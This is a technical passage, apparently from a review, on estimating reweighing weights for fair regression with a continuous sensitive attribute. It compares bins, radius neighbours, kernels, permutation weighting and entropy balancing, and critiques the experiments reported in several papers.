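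The best bandwidth for estimating a density differs from the best one for the weights. When a model averages over everyone, random errors in different people's weights partly cancel, but bias doesn't, because smoothing consistently makes the weights too even throughout the data. A window narrower than the best one for the density therefore removes more of the overall dependence. In the tails, the random errors are so large that a wider window is better, so no single bandwidth suits both the tails and the overall dependence.

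The ratio also needs one bandwidth for all three densities, as the previous section explained, so tuning each density separately can make the ratio less accurate. Comte and Marie (2020), in *On a Nadaraya-Watson Estimator with Two Bandwidths*, found this in regression, where the estimate is one kernel estimate divided by another. They developed a way to choose a bandwidth for each kernel estimate and showed that both estimates were accurate, but a single cross-validated bandwidth gave a much better ratio when the data had little noise. The two approaches did about equally well when the data had a lot of noise.

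Epidemiologists map disease risk by dividing the density of cases by the density of the population at risk. Davies, Marshall and Hazelton (2017), in *Tutorial on kernel estimation of continuous spatial and spatiotemporal relative risk*, provide software that chooses the bandwidth for that ratio jointly, and they describe bandwidth selection as an active area of research.

The two-variable rule would give a bandwidth of 0.32 for the half of the crime data that Xi and Yu trained on, 0.27 for their simulated data and 0.21 for their law student data. Their bandwidth of 0.2 is narrower than the rule's value for the two smaller datasets and about equal to it for the largest.

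### Choosing from the data

Cross-validated likelihood compares bandwidths by how well they predict people left out of the estimate. For each candidate bandwidth h, the program computes the leave-one-out joint density at every person's position and averages the logarithms. Without the leave-one-out step, the program would always choose the smallest candidate, because a person's own bump gets taller without limit as h shrinks.

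This method is sensitive to isolated people. If someone's nearest neighbour is 0.8 away, that neighbour's contribution to the logarithm is −8 at h = 0.2 and −32 at h = 0.1, apart from constants. A few such people can lead the method to choose a wide bandwidth. With bins or a flat window, a person with nobody nearby has an estimated density of zero, so the logarithm is minus infinity and that width is ruled out.

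A more direct method is to estimate the three densities from one part of the data, use them to weight the other part, and measure the remaining dependence between A and Y there. Using separate data matters most for bins, because if no cell is empty, the weights make the binned variables exactly independent in the sample that produced them, however many bins there are.

This check is noisy in small samples because the people with the largest weights also have the most influence on the correlation. In the normal example with r = 0.4 and h = 0.2, the standard error of the weighted correlation among 500 held-out people is about 0.09, even if the densities are estimated from unlimited data. That is twice the standard error for unweighted independent data, and too large to distinguish a bandwidth that leaves a correlation of 0.01 from one that leaves 0.08. With 50,000 held-out people, the standard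 error is about 0.009 and the comparison becomes useful.

For a sample of about 1,000, it is reasonable to start from the value given by the two-variable rule and also try values down to half of that, here about 0.15 to 0.3. If several values give similar residual dependence, the one with the largest effective sample size is preferable.

The last option is to train a model with each set of weights and choose the set that gives the fairest predictions. Xi and Yu selected their bandwidth this way, using a separation score on the training data. This method directly targets fair predictions, but a model that predicts the same value for everybody gets a perfect score, so the analyst also has to consider accuracy. Any unfairness that the score doesn't detect will also be missed when choosing the weights.

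### Measuring separation

Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, propose two measures of separation for a continuous outcome and a categorical attribute. With two groups and a prediction S, the first is the average of the ratio

P(S | A = 1, Y) / P(S | A = 0, Y)

which is 1 for everyone if separation holds. To avoid estimating these densities, they use Bayes' theorem to rewrite the ratio as

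[P(A = 1 | Y, S) / P(A = 0 | Y, S)] × [P(A = 0 | Y) / P(A = 1 | Y)]

and train two classifiers, one that predicts the group from the outcome and the prediction, and one that predicts it from the outcome alone. If separation holds, knowing the prediction doesn't help to identify the group of someone whose outcome is already known.

Their second measure uses the same classifiers but averages a logarithm:

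I = average of log( P(a | y, s) / P(a | y) )

This estimates the mutual information between A and the prediction, conditional on the outcome. Dividing it by the average of −log P(a | y) puts it on a scale from 0, where separation holds, to 1, where the outcome and the prediction together determine A.

Both measures can detect differences that don't show up in averages. Steinberg and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose predictions were equally accurate on average in both groups but more scattered in one. The ratio was 1.73 and the normalised information was 0.32, compared with 1.02 and −0.01 when the predictions were fair. They found the information measure more stable numerically, because a single person with a tiny probability in the denominator can dominate the average ratio.

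A weak classifier makes either measure too favourable, because the result looks the same whether the classifier misses a pattern or there is no pattern to find. Steinberg et al. acknowledge that these two cases are hard to tell apart, as do Xi and Yu.

Xi and Yu extended the information measure to a continuous attribute by replacing the classifiers with two linear regressions that predict A. They treat the errors of each regression as normal, with a standard deviation equal to the root mean square of its residuals. Let σ₁ be that figure for the regression on the outcome and the prediction, and σ₂ for the regression on the outcome alone. The exponents of the two normal densities average to the same number and cancel, which leaves

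C = log(σ₂ / σ₁) = −½ log(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the partial correlation between A and the prediction, meaning the correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of Y from both.

The scores are easier to interpret as partial correlations. In the crime data, kernel weights reduce the score for the Black share of residents from 0.201 to 0.022, which corresponds to a fall in the partial correlation from 0.58 to 0.21. This is a large improvement, but a clear dependence remains.

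The score C can be zero even when a model's errors depend strongly on A. Suppose A is age, ages are symmetric around the mean, and the model's predictions are too high for the youngest and oldest people and too low for those in between. The partial correlation, and therefore C, can then be zero. C is also zero if the predictions are right on average at every age but much less accurate for older people.

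The printed formula contains a mistake that anyone implementing the measure should correct. The second regression should predict A from the outcome, but Xi and Yu write it with the prediction as the input. As written, the formula measures sufficiency, a different criterion that requires A and Y to be independent among people with the same prediction. An unweighted linear regression that has A among its inputs would score zero by that formula on its training data, because least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with both A and the predictions. The unweighted model's reported score was 0.201, so the code probably used the correct regression.

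Other measures can detect curved dependence, but most of them concern demographic parity. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (Störck, Hinder and Hammer, 2025) describes several, including the largest correlation achievable by transforming the two variables. The computing time usually grows with the square or cube of the number of people, so the paper uses census data from Montana, one of the less populous states.

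### How much the score depends on the estimator

The ratio measure can rank the same models very differently depending on how it is estimated. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, trained 22 models on each of three datasets: about 20,000 law students, 2,000 communities with crime rates, and 1,300 people with medical insurance costs. They scored every model with several versions of the measure and computed the rank correlation between each pair of versions, which is 1 when both put the models in the same order.

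The table compares each classifier with ordinary logistic regression when measuring separation.

| Classifier | Law students | Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lasso | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Kernel logistic regression, Gaussian | 0.89 | 0.12 | −0.40 |
| Kernel logistic regression, polynomial | 0.39 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

Ridge and lasso are logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. With only two inputs the penalty changes little, so their agreement isn't evidence of accuracy. The kernel versions can fit curved boundaries, and on two of the three datasets their rankings were almost unrelated to the linear ones. Methods that estimate the ratio directly, without a classifier, also disagreed with logistic regression and with each other.

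The study compares logistic regression with the polynomial version in two separate experiments. On the crime data, the rank correlation was −0.07 in one and 0.69 in the other, so the ranking may change when the same two methods are run again.

Almajed and colleagues trace part of the problem to probabilities close to 1. If a classifier's probability rises from 0.9990 to 0.9999, the odds rise from 999 to 9,999. For one model on the crime data, 112 communities had probabilities above 0.999. The demographic parity score, which uses a similar ratio, was 79.78. Capping the probabilities at 0.999 reduced it to 46.17, a cap of 0.99 reduced it to 8.19, and a cap of 0.9 reduced it to 0.94.

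The last figure looks like almost perfect fairness only because a seemingly harmless cap hid an extreme violation. The true average can't be below 1, because with exact probabilities the ratio averages exactly 1 in the group in its denominator and at least 1 in the other group.

They also simulated 40 datasets with known true scores for demographic parity, in which the gap between two groups grew from 0 to 3.9 standard deviations. The average rank correlation between the estimated and true scores was 0.94 for gaps below 1 and 0.66 for gaps of 3 or more. Logistic regression still reached 0.96 at the largest gaps, while the polynomial version fell to −0.21. Capping probabilities at 0.99 made the classifiers agree much better on the simulated data but helped only in some cases on the real data.

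These results apply to the ratio with a two-group attribute. The information measure is less sensitive to extreme values because it uses a logarithm, which rises only from 6.9 to 9.2 for the same change from 999 to 9,999. The score that Xi and Yu use is probably even more stable, but partly because it can detect only linear dependence. A fairness claim based on any of these scores should hold with both a linear and a flexible estimator.

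### Checking the weights

A poor separation score could come from the weights or from the assumptions about the features, so the weights need their own checks. *Independence weights for causal inference with continuous treatments* (Huling, Greifer and Chen, 2021) lists three properties of the true weights in the equivalent epidemiological problem: they average 1, leave the distribution of each variable unchanged, and make the two variables independent.

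**The first things to check are the mean weight, the largest weight and the effective sample size.** Before any rescaling, a mean slightly below 1 is expected, since kernel weights with h = 0.2 average 0.98 in the normal example even with unlimited data. The means and standard deviations of A and Y should be about the same with and without the weights. It also helps to count the people whose own bump supplies more than half of their joint density, because their weights reflect little of the data around them.

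A low effective sample size is acceptable only if the weights have also reduced the dependence. *Causal Analysis of Multidimensional Dietary Data to Assess Effects on All-Cause Mortality* reports both figures for weights that cover several parts of people's diets at once. The effective sample size fell from 12,635 to 5,308, but the largest correlation between diet and a background characteristic fell only from 0.50 to 0.41. The average correlation was 0.06 before weighting and 0.04 after it, so anyone checking only the average would have missed the large correlation that remained.

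**The next step is to measure the dependence that remains.** The weighted correlation between A and Y is the simplest measure. Epidemiologists often accept values below 0.1, as *The association between pre-pregnancy and first-trimester hair cortisol and preterm birth* does for the correlations between a hormone level and possible confounders. This threshold is a convention, and in that study the average correlation was already below it before weighting, at no more than 0.073.

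A correlation near zero doesn't rule out curved dependence. Plotting the weighted mean and standard deviation of Y across ten or so intervals of A is a quick way to look for it. Both should be roughly flat. If the weights come from bins, the intervals should have different cut points from the bins, because the weights have already removed dependence between the original bins.

Distance covariance measures such patterns. For every pair of people, the program computes the distance between them on A and on Y. It adjusts each distance by subtracting the two people's average distances to everyone and adding the overall average. It then multiplies the pair's two adjusted distances together, multiplies the result by both people's weights, and averages over all pairs. Without weights, the population value is zero only if A and Y are independent.

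With weights, distance covariance can also be zero when the variables are dependent, if the weights have changed the distribution of A or Y. Huling and colleagues therefore add two terms that measure those changes, and prove that the total is zero only if the weights achieve independence and preserve both distributions. The weights must first be rescaled to average 1. *Weighted Spline-Expanded Networks with Distributional Balancing for Continuous Treatment Effects* (2026) uses the same weighted distance covariance. The total has no natural scale, so it needs two reference values, one from the unweighted data and one from the same data with the outcomes shuffled at random.

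**The next check is how stable the weights are.** The analyst can recompute them on random halves of the data, drawn without replacement, and compare each person's weight across halves. This is better than the usual bootstrap, which draws some people more than once. A duplicate is a neighbour at distance zero, so it counts the person again in their own neighbourhood and makes isolated people's weights look more stable than they are.

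The analyst can test the choice of smoothing parameter by halving and doubling it. In the normal example, doubling the bandwidth from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the remaining correlation from 0.04 to 0.13 with unlimited data. If the trained model's fairness or accuracy changes substantially between the halved and doubled values, the conclusion depends on the smoothing, and the analyst should report the results for all three values.

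**Truncation is the last step, used only if a few weights still dominate.** It replaces every weight above a chosen percentile with the value at that percentile. The table shows its effect on the true weights in the normal example with a correlation of 0.4.

| Truncation | Largest weight | Effective sample size | Correlation restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 71% | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 3.0 | 85% | 0.06 |
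| 95th percentile | 1.7 | 91% | 0.12 |

The 1% of people with the largest weights hold about 5% of the total weight but account for a quarter of the sum of squared weights, so truncating their weights improves precision a lot. It also introduces a bias that more data won't remove. Smoothing involves almost the same trade-off. With unlimited data, h = 0.25 also leaves a correlation of 0.06, with an effective sample size of 83%. Truncating weights estimated with a wide bandwidth therefore adds a second bias of the same kind.

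Huling and colleagues note that truncation can seem ad hoc and may change the population that the results describe. In reweighing, it reduces the influence of people with rare combinations of A and Y. It does not correct the weights of isolated people whose weights are too small because of the self-count. Analysts should fix the percentile in advance and report it along with the number of people affected. They should also rescale the truncated weights to a mean of 1 and check again for residual dependence.

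## What experiments show about the three estimators

The comparisons so far rest mostly on an example with normally distributed data, where one can calculate the true weights. There is less experimental evidence, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare bins, neighbours and kernels for computing reweighing weights. Xi and Yu compared neighbours with kernels but left out bins. Other researchers have compared bins with kernels for measuring unfair predictions. Epidemiologists have tested bins for computing weights, but not against neighbours or kernels.

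### Neighbours and kernels on the same data

Xi and Yu split each dataset randomly in half, fitted a weighted linear regression to one half and scored its predictions on the other. They did this 20 times and reported the averages. They used a radius of 0.5 and a bandwidth of 0.2 throughout.

In Xi and Yu's simulated data, the model uses gender, age and height to predict how high each of 5,000 people can jump. Muscle power also affects the jump but isn't an input to the model. Xi and Yu generated these data themselves, so they could also compute weights from the exact densities. The crime data cover 1,994 US communities and have 119 features. Their sensitive attribute is the Black share of residents, either alone or together with the white and Asian shares.

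The table gives the separation violation C, which is 0 when a linear test finds no dependence between predictions and the attribute among people with the same outcome. It also gives R², the proportion of variation in the outcome that the model explains.

| Data and attribute | | No weights | Exact densities | Neighbours | Kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, age | C | 0.124 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
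| | R² | 0.594 | 0.566 | 0.577 | 0.555 |
| Crime, Black share alone | C | 0.205 | – | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| | R² | 0.632 | – | 0.532 | 0.538 |
| Crime, three shares together (C for the Black share) | C | 0.201 | – | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| | R² | 0.635 | – | 0.529 | 0.493 |

Both estimators removed most of the violation. Expressed as a partial correlation, the violation for age fell from 0.47 to 0.10 with neighbours and 0.13 with kernels, compared with 0.08 with the exact densities. Estimating the densities was therefore only slightly less effective than using the exact ones on these data. For the Black share alone, the partial correlation fell from 0.58 to about 0.15 with either estimator.

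On the crime data, reweighing lowered R² by about ten percentage points. The mean squared error rose from 0.020 to 0.024 with radius neighbours and 0.025 with kernels, an increase of 20–25%. Xi and Yu call the accuracy comparable to the unweighted model's, which seems generous.

With one attribute, neighbours did slightly better than kernels. Based on smoothing alone, neighbour weights should leave more of the dependence in place, because a radius of 0.5 smooths about as much as a bandwidth of 0.29. The self-count may explain this result. At these settings, it lowers the weights of isolated people more with kernels than with neighbours, so kernels lose more of the correction in the tails.

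With three attributes, the kernel version left less of the violation than the neighbour version but also explained less of the variation in crime. Xi and Yu report results for only one radius and one bandwidth, so this doesn't show that either estimator is better. A different radius might have given the neighbour version the same fairness and accuracy as the kernel version.

### Why a linear regression does well on this test

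The results on the crime data are better than one would expect from the theory. Xi and Yu's proof assumes that the features are independent of the attribute among people with the same outcome, which is unlikely to be true of the crime data. The assumption also fails in their simulated data, where age, height and power together determine how high a person jumps. Among people who jump equally high, those whose age is a disadvantage tend to be taller or stronger.

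A property of least squares offers an explanation. Suppose that the average prediction among people with attribute a and outcome y is a straight-line function of both:

average prediction = c + βa + γy

The violation C is zero when β is zero. Reweighing changes how much each combination of a and y counts, but not the mix of people within it, so a given model has the same β and γ with and without the weights.

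A least-squares regression that has A among its inputs leaves errors that are uncorrelated with A in the data used to fit it. In the weighted data, the predictions Ŷ therefore have the same covariance with A as the outcome does:

cov(A, Ŷ) = cov(A, Y)

The straight-line formula gives a second expression for the left-hand side, β var(A) + γ cov(A, Y). Setting the two equal and solving for β gives

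β = (1 − γ) cov(A, Y) / var(A)

where the covariance and variance are those in the weighted data. If the weights remove the correlation between A and Y, then β is zero and so is C. Nothing in this argument requires the features to be independent of A. For jointly normal data, separation then holds completely.

Because the regression and the score are both linear, the experiment mainly tests whether the weights remove the correlation between the attribute and the outcome. Neighbours and kernels both do that well, and fine bins probably would too. Small remaining correlations also have little effect on the score, C, which for small values is about half the square of the partial correlation. Cutting the correlation to a quarter therefore cuts C to about a sixteenth.

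The argument fails when the average prediction is a curved function of a and y, and it applies only to averages. It does not guarantee that a tree model or a neural network trained with the same weights would do as well, or that the linear model's predictions are equally accurate at every age.

### Law students, categories and photographs

The law school data cover 22,407 students. The outcome, first-year grades, is continuous, but the sensitive attribute, race, has only two groups, Black and white. This case is easier because it requires only a density of grades for each group.

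| Law students | No weights | Neighbours | Kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio measure of separation (1 is ideal) | 1.240 | 1.032 | 1.036 |
| Information measure (0 is ideal) | 0.056 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| C (0 is ideal) | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| R² | 0.526 | 0.543 | 0.516 |

The two estimators are practically tied, as they were when Xi and Yu divided the crime data into two racial groups and the ratio fell from 1.579 to 1.099 and 1.105. These differences are too small to rank the estimators by. Almajed and colleagues found that just changing the method used to estimate the ratio can reorder a set of models.

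When the outcome and the sensitive attribute are both categorical, the two estimators reproduce ordinary reweighing. Xi and Yu's tests with gender on credit and heart-disease data therefore provide no evidence about continuous data.

The experiments show that correct weights don't improve every measure. On the credit data, the difference between men and women in the rate of correctly identified good risks rose from 0.021 to 0.031, while an average that also counts false positives fell from 0.071 to 0.004.

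For age on the same two datasets, the radius-neighbour and kernel estimators give the same accuracy, C and third score to three decimal places. Two different estimators would rarely match so closely on a continuous attribute, so Xi and Yu may have grouped the ages.

Xi and Yu tried a neural network only once, to predict attractiveness ratings from 5,500 photographs of faces. The sensitive attributes were sex and race, so this wasn't a test of a continuous attribute either. There was little unfairness to remove. When the network was trained on the average rating from 60 people, the information measure for sex fell from 0.026 to 0.013 with radius neighbours and to 0.023 with kernel density estimation. When it was trained on one person's ratings, the same measure for race rose from 0.003 to 0.012 with radius neighbours. Xi and Yu describe these results as not very informative.

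### How far to trust these results

The most important gap is the lack of a comparison with bins, which Xi and Yu rejected without testing. With unlimited data, bins half a standard deviation wide leave less correlation in the normal example than Xi and Yu's bandwidth does. But a sample of 997 would leave many cells empty at that width, so it is hard to guess how a real comparison would turn out.

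The experiments also didn't include the simplest alternative, dropping the sensitive attribute from the model. Under the assumption in the proof, this achieves separation without weights.

Xi and Yu compared the weights with three rival methods on the crime data with the continuous Black share. The rivals left violations of 0.048 to 0.077, while the weights left 0.011 and 0.013. But the rivals were designed for individual fairness, demographic parity and fairness in ranking pairs of people, not separation, as Xi and Yu acknowledge.

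The competing methods probably weren't trained on the continuous share either. Their accuracy figures match those from the test with two racial groups to three decimals, which suggests that Xi and Yu trained them on the two groups and then evaluated them on the continuous share. Some of reweighing's advantage may therefore come from using a finer attribute.

The published tables have no error bars. With 997 test communities, the standard error of a partial correlation is about 0.03, while the difference between neighbours and kernels for the Black share is about 0.01. Averaging over 20 splits reduces the variation due to the choice of split, but not the sampling error from having only 1,994 communities. If both estimators used the same splits, they share much of the noise, and the difference between them could be more precise than the standard error of 0.03 suggests, but the tables don't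 give enough information to check.

The accuracy figures also need some caution. On the law data, neighbour weights gave a slightly higher mean squared error than no weights (0.074 against 0.073), but also a higher R² (0.543 against 0.526). On the same test data, a higher error means a lower R², so either the two results come from different test sets or one of the figures is wrong. Differences of one or two percentage points in R² therefore mean little.

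Xi and Yu tuned the bandwidth with C, the score they report. They did not use the test data for this, but tuning with C still gives the weights an advantage over methods that optimise something else. It also means the reported results are for a bandwidth chosen to do well on a linear score.

The correlation of 0.99 between their estimated and true densities adds little support, because their sensitive attribute was gender. They only had to estimate one density of jump height for men and another for women, whereas the weights for age need a two-dimensional density, which is harder to estimate.

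The results are good evidence that radius neighbours and kernel density estimation can both remove most of the linear dependence at a moderate correlation, but not that either is better than the other or than bins.

### Bins and kernels for measuring unfairness

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness*, did compare bins with kernels, but for a different task. They wanted to measure how far a model's predictions depend on a continuous attribute, and to penalise that dependence during training. Their measure is the average of

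|m(a) − m|

over everyone, where m(a) is the average prediction for people with attribute a and m is the average for the whole population. It is zero when every age, for example, gets the same average prediction.

To estimate m(a), one can average the predictions in a bin or take a kernel-weighted average over people with similar attribute values. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with the best settings, the mean squared error of the measure shrinks at least as fast as N^(−2/3) with bins and N^(−4/5) with kernels, where N is the sample size. These match the rates for estimating the density of one variable, but reweighing needs a joint density, for which both rates are slower.

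The theorem assumes only that m(a) has a limited slope, but Jiang and colleagues use second derivatives in the proof for kernels. They therefore assume a smoother curve for kernels than for bins, which favours kernels. If only the slope is limited, the general guarantee for kernels is no better than N^(−2/3).

The rate for bins is also an upper limit, so the actual error can be smaller. If m(a) is above the overall average throughout a bin, the bin's average gives exactly the right contribution to the measure. Binning introduces error only where m(a) crosses the overall average within a bin, because positive and negative differences then cancel.

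One of Jiang and colleagues' own simulations shows how little this can matter. The attribute and the predictions are jointly normal, and the true value of the measure is 0.399. With unlimited data, two bins split at the mean give exactly that value. But when the same kind of split is used for reweighing, it reduces a correlation of 0.4 only to 0.25. How well an estimator measures unfairness is therefore a poor guide to how well it computes weights.

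In the simulations, the error with bins depended heavily on their width, while kernels gave similar errors across a range of bandwidths. One likely reason is that the measure takes absolute values, so random differences between bins add up instead of cancelling. For 1,000 people whose predictions are unrelated to the attribute and have a variance of 2, the expected measure is about 0.07 with five equally filled bins and 0.25 with fifty, although the true value is 0. Very narrow kernels inflate the measure in the same way.

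Jiang and colleagues also varied the means, variances and covariance of the normal data one at a time, with 1,000 people in each sample. Kernels had a lower error than bins in every case. This is the most direct evidence that kernels make better use of a limited sample than bins do, at least when only one variable needs smoothing.

The tests on real data used the measure as a penalty when training a small neural network. On the UCI Adult census data, the network predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, with age as the sensitive attribute. On the crime data, it predicted the crime rate, with the Black share of residents as the sensitive attribute. The results, averaged over five runs, compare the kernel penalty with a bin penalty and two other approaches.

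The kernel penalty gave the best combination of accuracy and fairness on both datasets. On the census data, accuracy was more than 1% higher than with the alternatives when the measure was below 0.02. On the crime data, the average absolute error was more than 2% lower. Jiang and colleagues say bins did worse because binning loses information about the order of the attribute's values.

The true unfairness of a model on real data is unknown, so the experiments used the kernel estimate to score every model. The kernel penalty therefore trained the network to lower the same quantity used to judge it, while the bin penalty lowered a different one. This choice could explain part of the difference between the two penalties' results. A fairer test would also score the models with bins, or with a measure that neither penalty uses.

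Jiang and colleagues decided against mutual information because its ratio of densities, which is the inverse of the true weight, is too sensitive where the density is low. Their preference for kernels therefore doesn't extend to calculating the reweighing weights.

### Bins as weights in epidemiology

Bins do much better in the epidemiological literature. In 2014, epidemiologists in Montreal tested several ways of computing stabilised weights for a continuous exposure on 3,000 simulated samples of 1,500 births each. They took the parents' ages and the mother's number of previous deliveries from real birth records in Quebec, then simulated an exposure that depended on these confounders and an outcome about as common as preterm birth. They aimed to estimate the effect of the exposure on the outcome.

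The experiments used one normal exposure with a constant spread and one skewed exposure with many zeros and a spread that grew with its mean. Most methods assumed a formula for the exposure's distribution, such as a normal curve. The alternative divided the exposure into 10, 15 or 20 quantile bins.

The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated effect and the largest weight in any sample.

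| Method | Constant spread: error | Largest weight | Skewed: error | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 0.0054 | 132 | 0.0049 | 10 |
| Normal curve with varying spread | 0.0054 | 65 | 0.0434 | 1,200,000 |
| Gamma curve | 0.0053 | 98 | 0.0033 | 41 |
| 10 bins | 0.0048 | 29 | 0.0032 | 16 |
| 15 bins | 0.0048 | 30 | 0.0052 | 265 |
| 20 bins | 0.0048 | 29 | 0.0036 | 75 |

Bins were among the best methods for both exposures. The normal curve with a varying spread produced the weights above a million, even though it was meant to suit the skewed exposure better than a constant spread. Fewer than 1% of the people in each sample caused the problem. The tails of a normal curve fall so fast that a modest difference in how far someone is from the mean under each curve produces a very large ratio. If a person is 5.4 standard deviations from the mean under the numerator's curve and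 6.8 under the denominator's, their weight is about 5,000.

Much of the advantage of bins comes from limiting the largest weights. For the exposure with a constant spread, truncating the normal-curve weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles gave an error of 0.0048, the same as bins. For the skewed exposure, using 10 bins instead of 15 reduced the error from 0.0052 to 0.0032.

These good results don't carry over directly to a grid of bins for reweighing, because the epidemiologists binned only the exposure. They estimated the probability of each bin from the confounders with a logistic model, which uses every birth in the sample to fit the same few coefficients. A rare combination of exposure and confounders therefore gets its weight from a smooth curve. A reweighing grid would base that weight on a cell with one or two people, or might have no cell for the combination.

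The dependence was also fairly weak. For the exposure with a constant spread, the confounders explained no more than about a fifth of the variation (a correlation of at most 0.44). The study judged the weights by the accuracy of the resulting effect estimate, a measure that favours low variance even if some dependence between exposure and confounders remains. The results show that bins can outperform a badly chosen formula, but they don't contradict those of Jiang and colleagues, because the study didn't test a neighbour or kernel estimator.

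Many variables in fairness problems, such as age in whole years, are only nearly continuous. Sack, Shepherd and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Probability Weights for Quasicontinuous Ordinal Exposures With a Binary Outcome*, studied exposures of this kind, such as the number of counselling sessions a couple attends out of 15. They ran 3,000 simulations with six exposures that differed in skewness and in how finely they were recorded. Of the five methods they compared, quantile bins and a new model based on the order of the values had the lowest mean squared error.

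Two methods that choose weights specifically to remove correlations with the confounders removed them very well. One of them had the least bias of the five methods but also the most variable results.

The ranking by mean squared error is the less relevant of Sack and colleagues' results for reweighing. An epidemiologist can accept some remaining dependence in exchange for a more precise effect estimate. The purpose of reweighing weights is to remove that dependence, so a method that leaves more of it has to be justified by the fairness and accuracy of the final model.

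## Estimating the ratio or the weights directly

Bins, neighbour counts and kernels all estimate densities and then divide them, which magnifies errors where the joint density is low. They also have to capture features of the data that cancel in the ratio, such as clusters of incomes at round numbers that are unrelated to the outcome.

If a few weights still dominate or the residual dependence stays high at every reasonable bandwidth, an analyst can use methods that avoid estimating the densities separately. Some estimate the density ratio in one step, and others choose the weights directly. Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from causal inference, where confounders take the place of the outcome Y. No published study appears to have used any of them to compute reweighing weights when the sensitive attribute and the outcome are both continuous.

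### Training a classifier on shuffled pairs

Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi (2019), in *Permutation Weighting*, turn the problem into a yes-or-no prediction:

1. Copy the data and shuffle Y in the copy, so that each person's a is paired with a random person's y.
2. Stack the two datasets and label each row as real or shuffled.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from a and y.
4. For each real person, take the predicted probability q that the row is shuffled. The weight is q / (1 − q).

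Shuffling breaks any link between the variables, so the shuffled pairs have density p(a) p(y), while the real pairs have density p(a, y). With equal numbers of both, the odds that a row at (a, y) is shuffled are p(a) p(y) / p(a, y), which is the true weight. If three-quarters of the rows near some point are shuffled, the weight there is 3.

The classifier has to be calibrated, meaning that 75% of the rows it gives a 0.75 probability of being shuffled are shuffled. If it gives those rows 0.9 instead, their weight is 9 rather than 3, although it still classifies them as shuffled. Arbour and colleagues therefore require a strictly proper scoring rule, a training loss that only the correct probabilities minimise. Logarithmic and squared loss qualify, but accuracy does not.

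The inputs matter too. A logistic regression on a and y alone learns nothing, because shuffling doesn't change the distribution of either variable, so it needs at least the product ay as an input. In the normal example with a correlation of 0.4, the logarithm of the true weight is

log w = −0.087 − 0.476ay + 0.095(a² + y²)

A logistic regression that also includes the two squares can therefore match the true weights everywhere, even in the tails. When the data's distribution is unknown, a more flexible classifier such as boosted decision trees is safer.

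The classifier's flexibility needs tuning, as a bandwidth does. A classifier that memorises its training rows gives every real person a q near 0, and one that is too rigid gives everyone 0.5, so all the weights are 1. Arbour and colleagues choose the settings that minimise the loss on held-out rows. In their simulation, that loss tracked the error of the final causal estimate, while the loss on the training rows did not. Computing each person's weight with a classifier trained on other people also helps.

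A single shuffle leaves some dependence by chance, so Arbour and colleagues average the weights from 100 shuffles. They tested the method on 2,915 people from a US income survey, with a simulated continuous exposure and outcome. Compared with no weights, weights from boosted trees cut the error of the estimated effect by about 25%, and weights from logistic regression cut it by half a percent. The other weighting methods they tried did worse than no weights.

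They also offer a proof that the bias shrinks with the classifier's excess loss. One step treats a small average loss as a limit on the error of every weight, which doesn't follow, because a classifier can be badly wrong about a rare combination and barely raise its average loss. Extra shuffles don't help, because they add shuffled rows near the rare combination but no real ones. At (2, −2) in the normal example, the correct probability is 0.93, and a classifier that gives 0.96 raises the weight from 13 to 24.

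### Fitting the ratio itself

Sugiyama and colleagues developed methods that fit a function g(a, y) to the weight by least squares. The true weight w is unknown, but the average of (g − w)² over real pairs equals the average of g² over real pairs, minus twice the average of g over shuffled pairs, plus a constant. The analyst can compute both averages from the data, but still has to choose the width of the bumps that make up g and the strength of a penalty. Almajed and colleagues used such methods to score the fairness of models, not to compute weights. For separation, the correlation between the rankings from one version and from logistic regression was 0.82 on the law student data and 0.40 on the insurance data. They report no value for the crime data.

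Another approach keeps the formula for bins but learns where to cut. *Balancing Partition Forest for Causal Weighting* (Angelim and Leite, 2026) grows a decision tree that splits on either variable, choosing the cut that most increases the dependence between the two variables that shows up across cells. Wherever the first cut falls, both halves have a weight of 1 and no dependence shows up, so the tree makes a few exploratory cuts. The analyst sets the minimum number of people in a cell or chooses it by cross-validation.

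A single tree is sensitive to small changes in the data, so Angelim and Leite take the harmonic mean of the weights from 50 trees, which limits the influence of any one large weight. If two trees give weights of 2 and 18, the combined weight is 3.6 rather than the arithmetic mean of 10.

They compared seven methods in 17 causal-inference settings and ranked them by the error of the estimated effect. With a simple weighted regression, the forest's average rank was 2.29, against 4.29 for permutation weighting and 4.65 for a single tree. With another way of using the weights, the forest's lead over permutation weighting was smaller, with average ranks of 2.12 and 2.59. Many of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The methods differed more clearly in speed. On 16,512 records, a single tree took 0.14 seconds, the forest 13 seconds, and permutation weighting with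 100 shuffles 107 seconds.

### Choosing weights that remove correlations

Covariate balancing finds the weights directly, without estimating a ratio. The analyst lists properties that the true weights would have, such as making the weighted correlation between A and Y zero, and a program finds weights with those properties. Many sets of weights usually qualify, so the program also needs a rule for choosing among them.

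Entropy balancing chooses the set closest to equal weights, by minimising

Σ wᵢ log wᵢ

subject to four conditions in its simplest form:

- The weights sum to n.
- The weighted mean of A equals its original mean.
- The weighted mean of Y equals its original mean.
- The weighted covariance, Σ wᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(yᵢ − ȳ), is zero.

In the normal example, these conditions are enough to make A and Y fully independent. With unlimited data, the solution is

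w = exp( −r a y / (1 − r²) ) / √(1 − r²)

and the effective sample size is 1 − r² as a share of n. At a correlation of 0.4 that is 84%, compared with 71% for the true weights. At 0.7 it is still 51%, although the mean square of the true weights is infinite. The price is a narrower population, because the variance of each variable falls from 1 to 1 − r². At a correlation of 0.7, the standard deviations fall to 0.71. Adding conditions that preserve the variances brings back the true weights, along with their unevenness.

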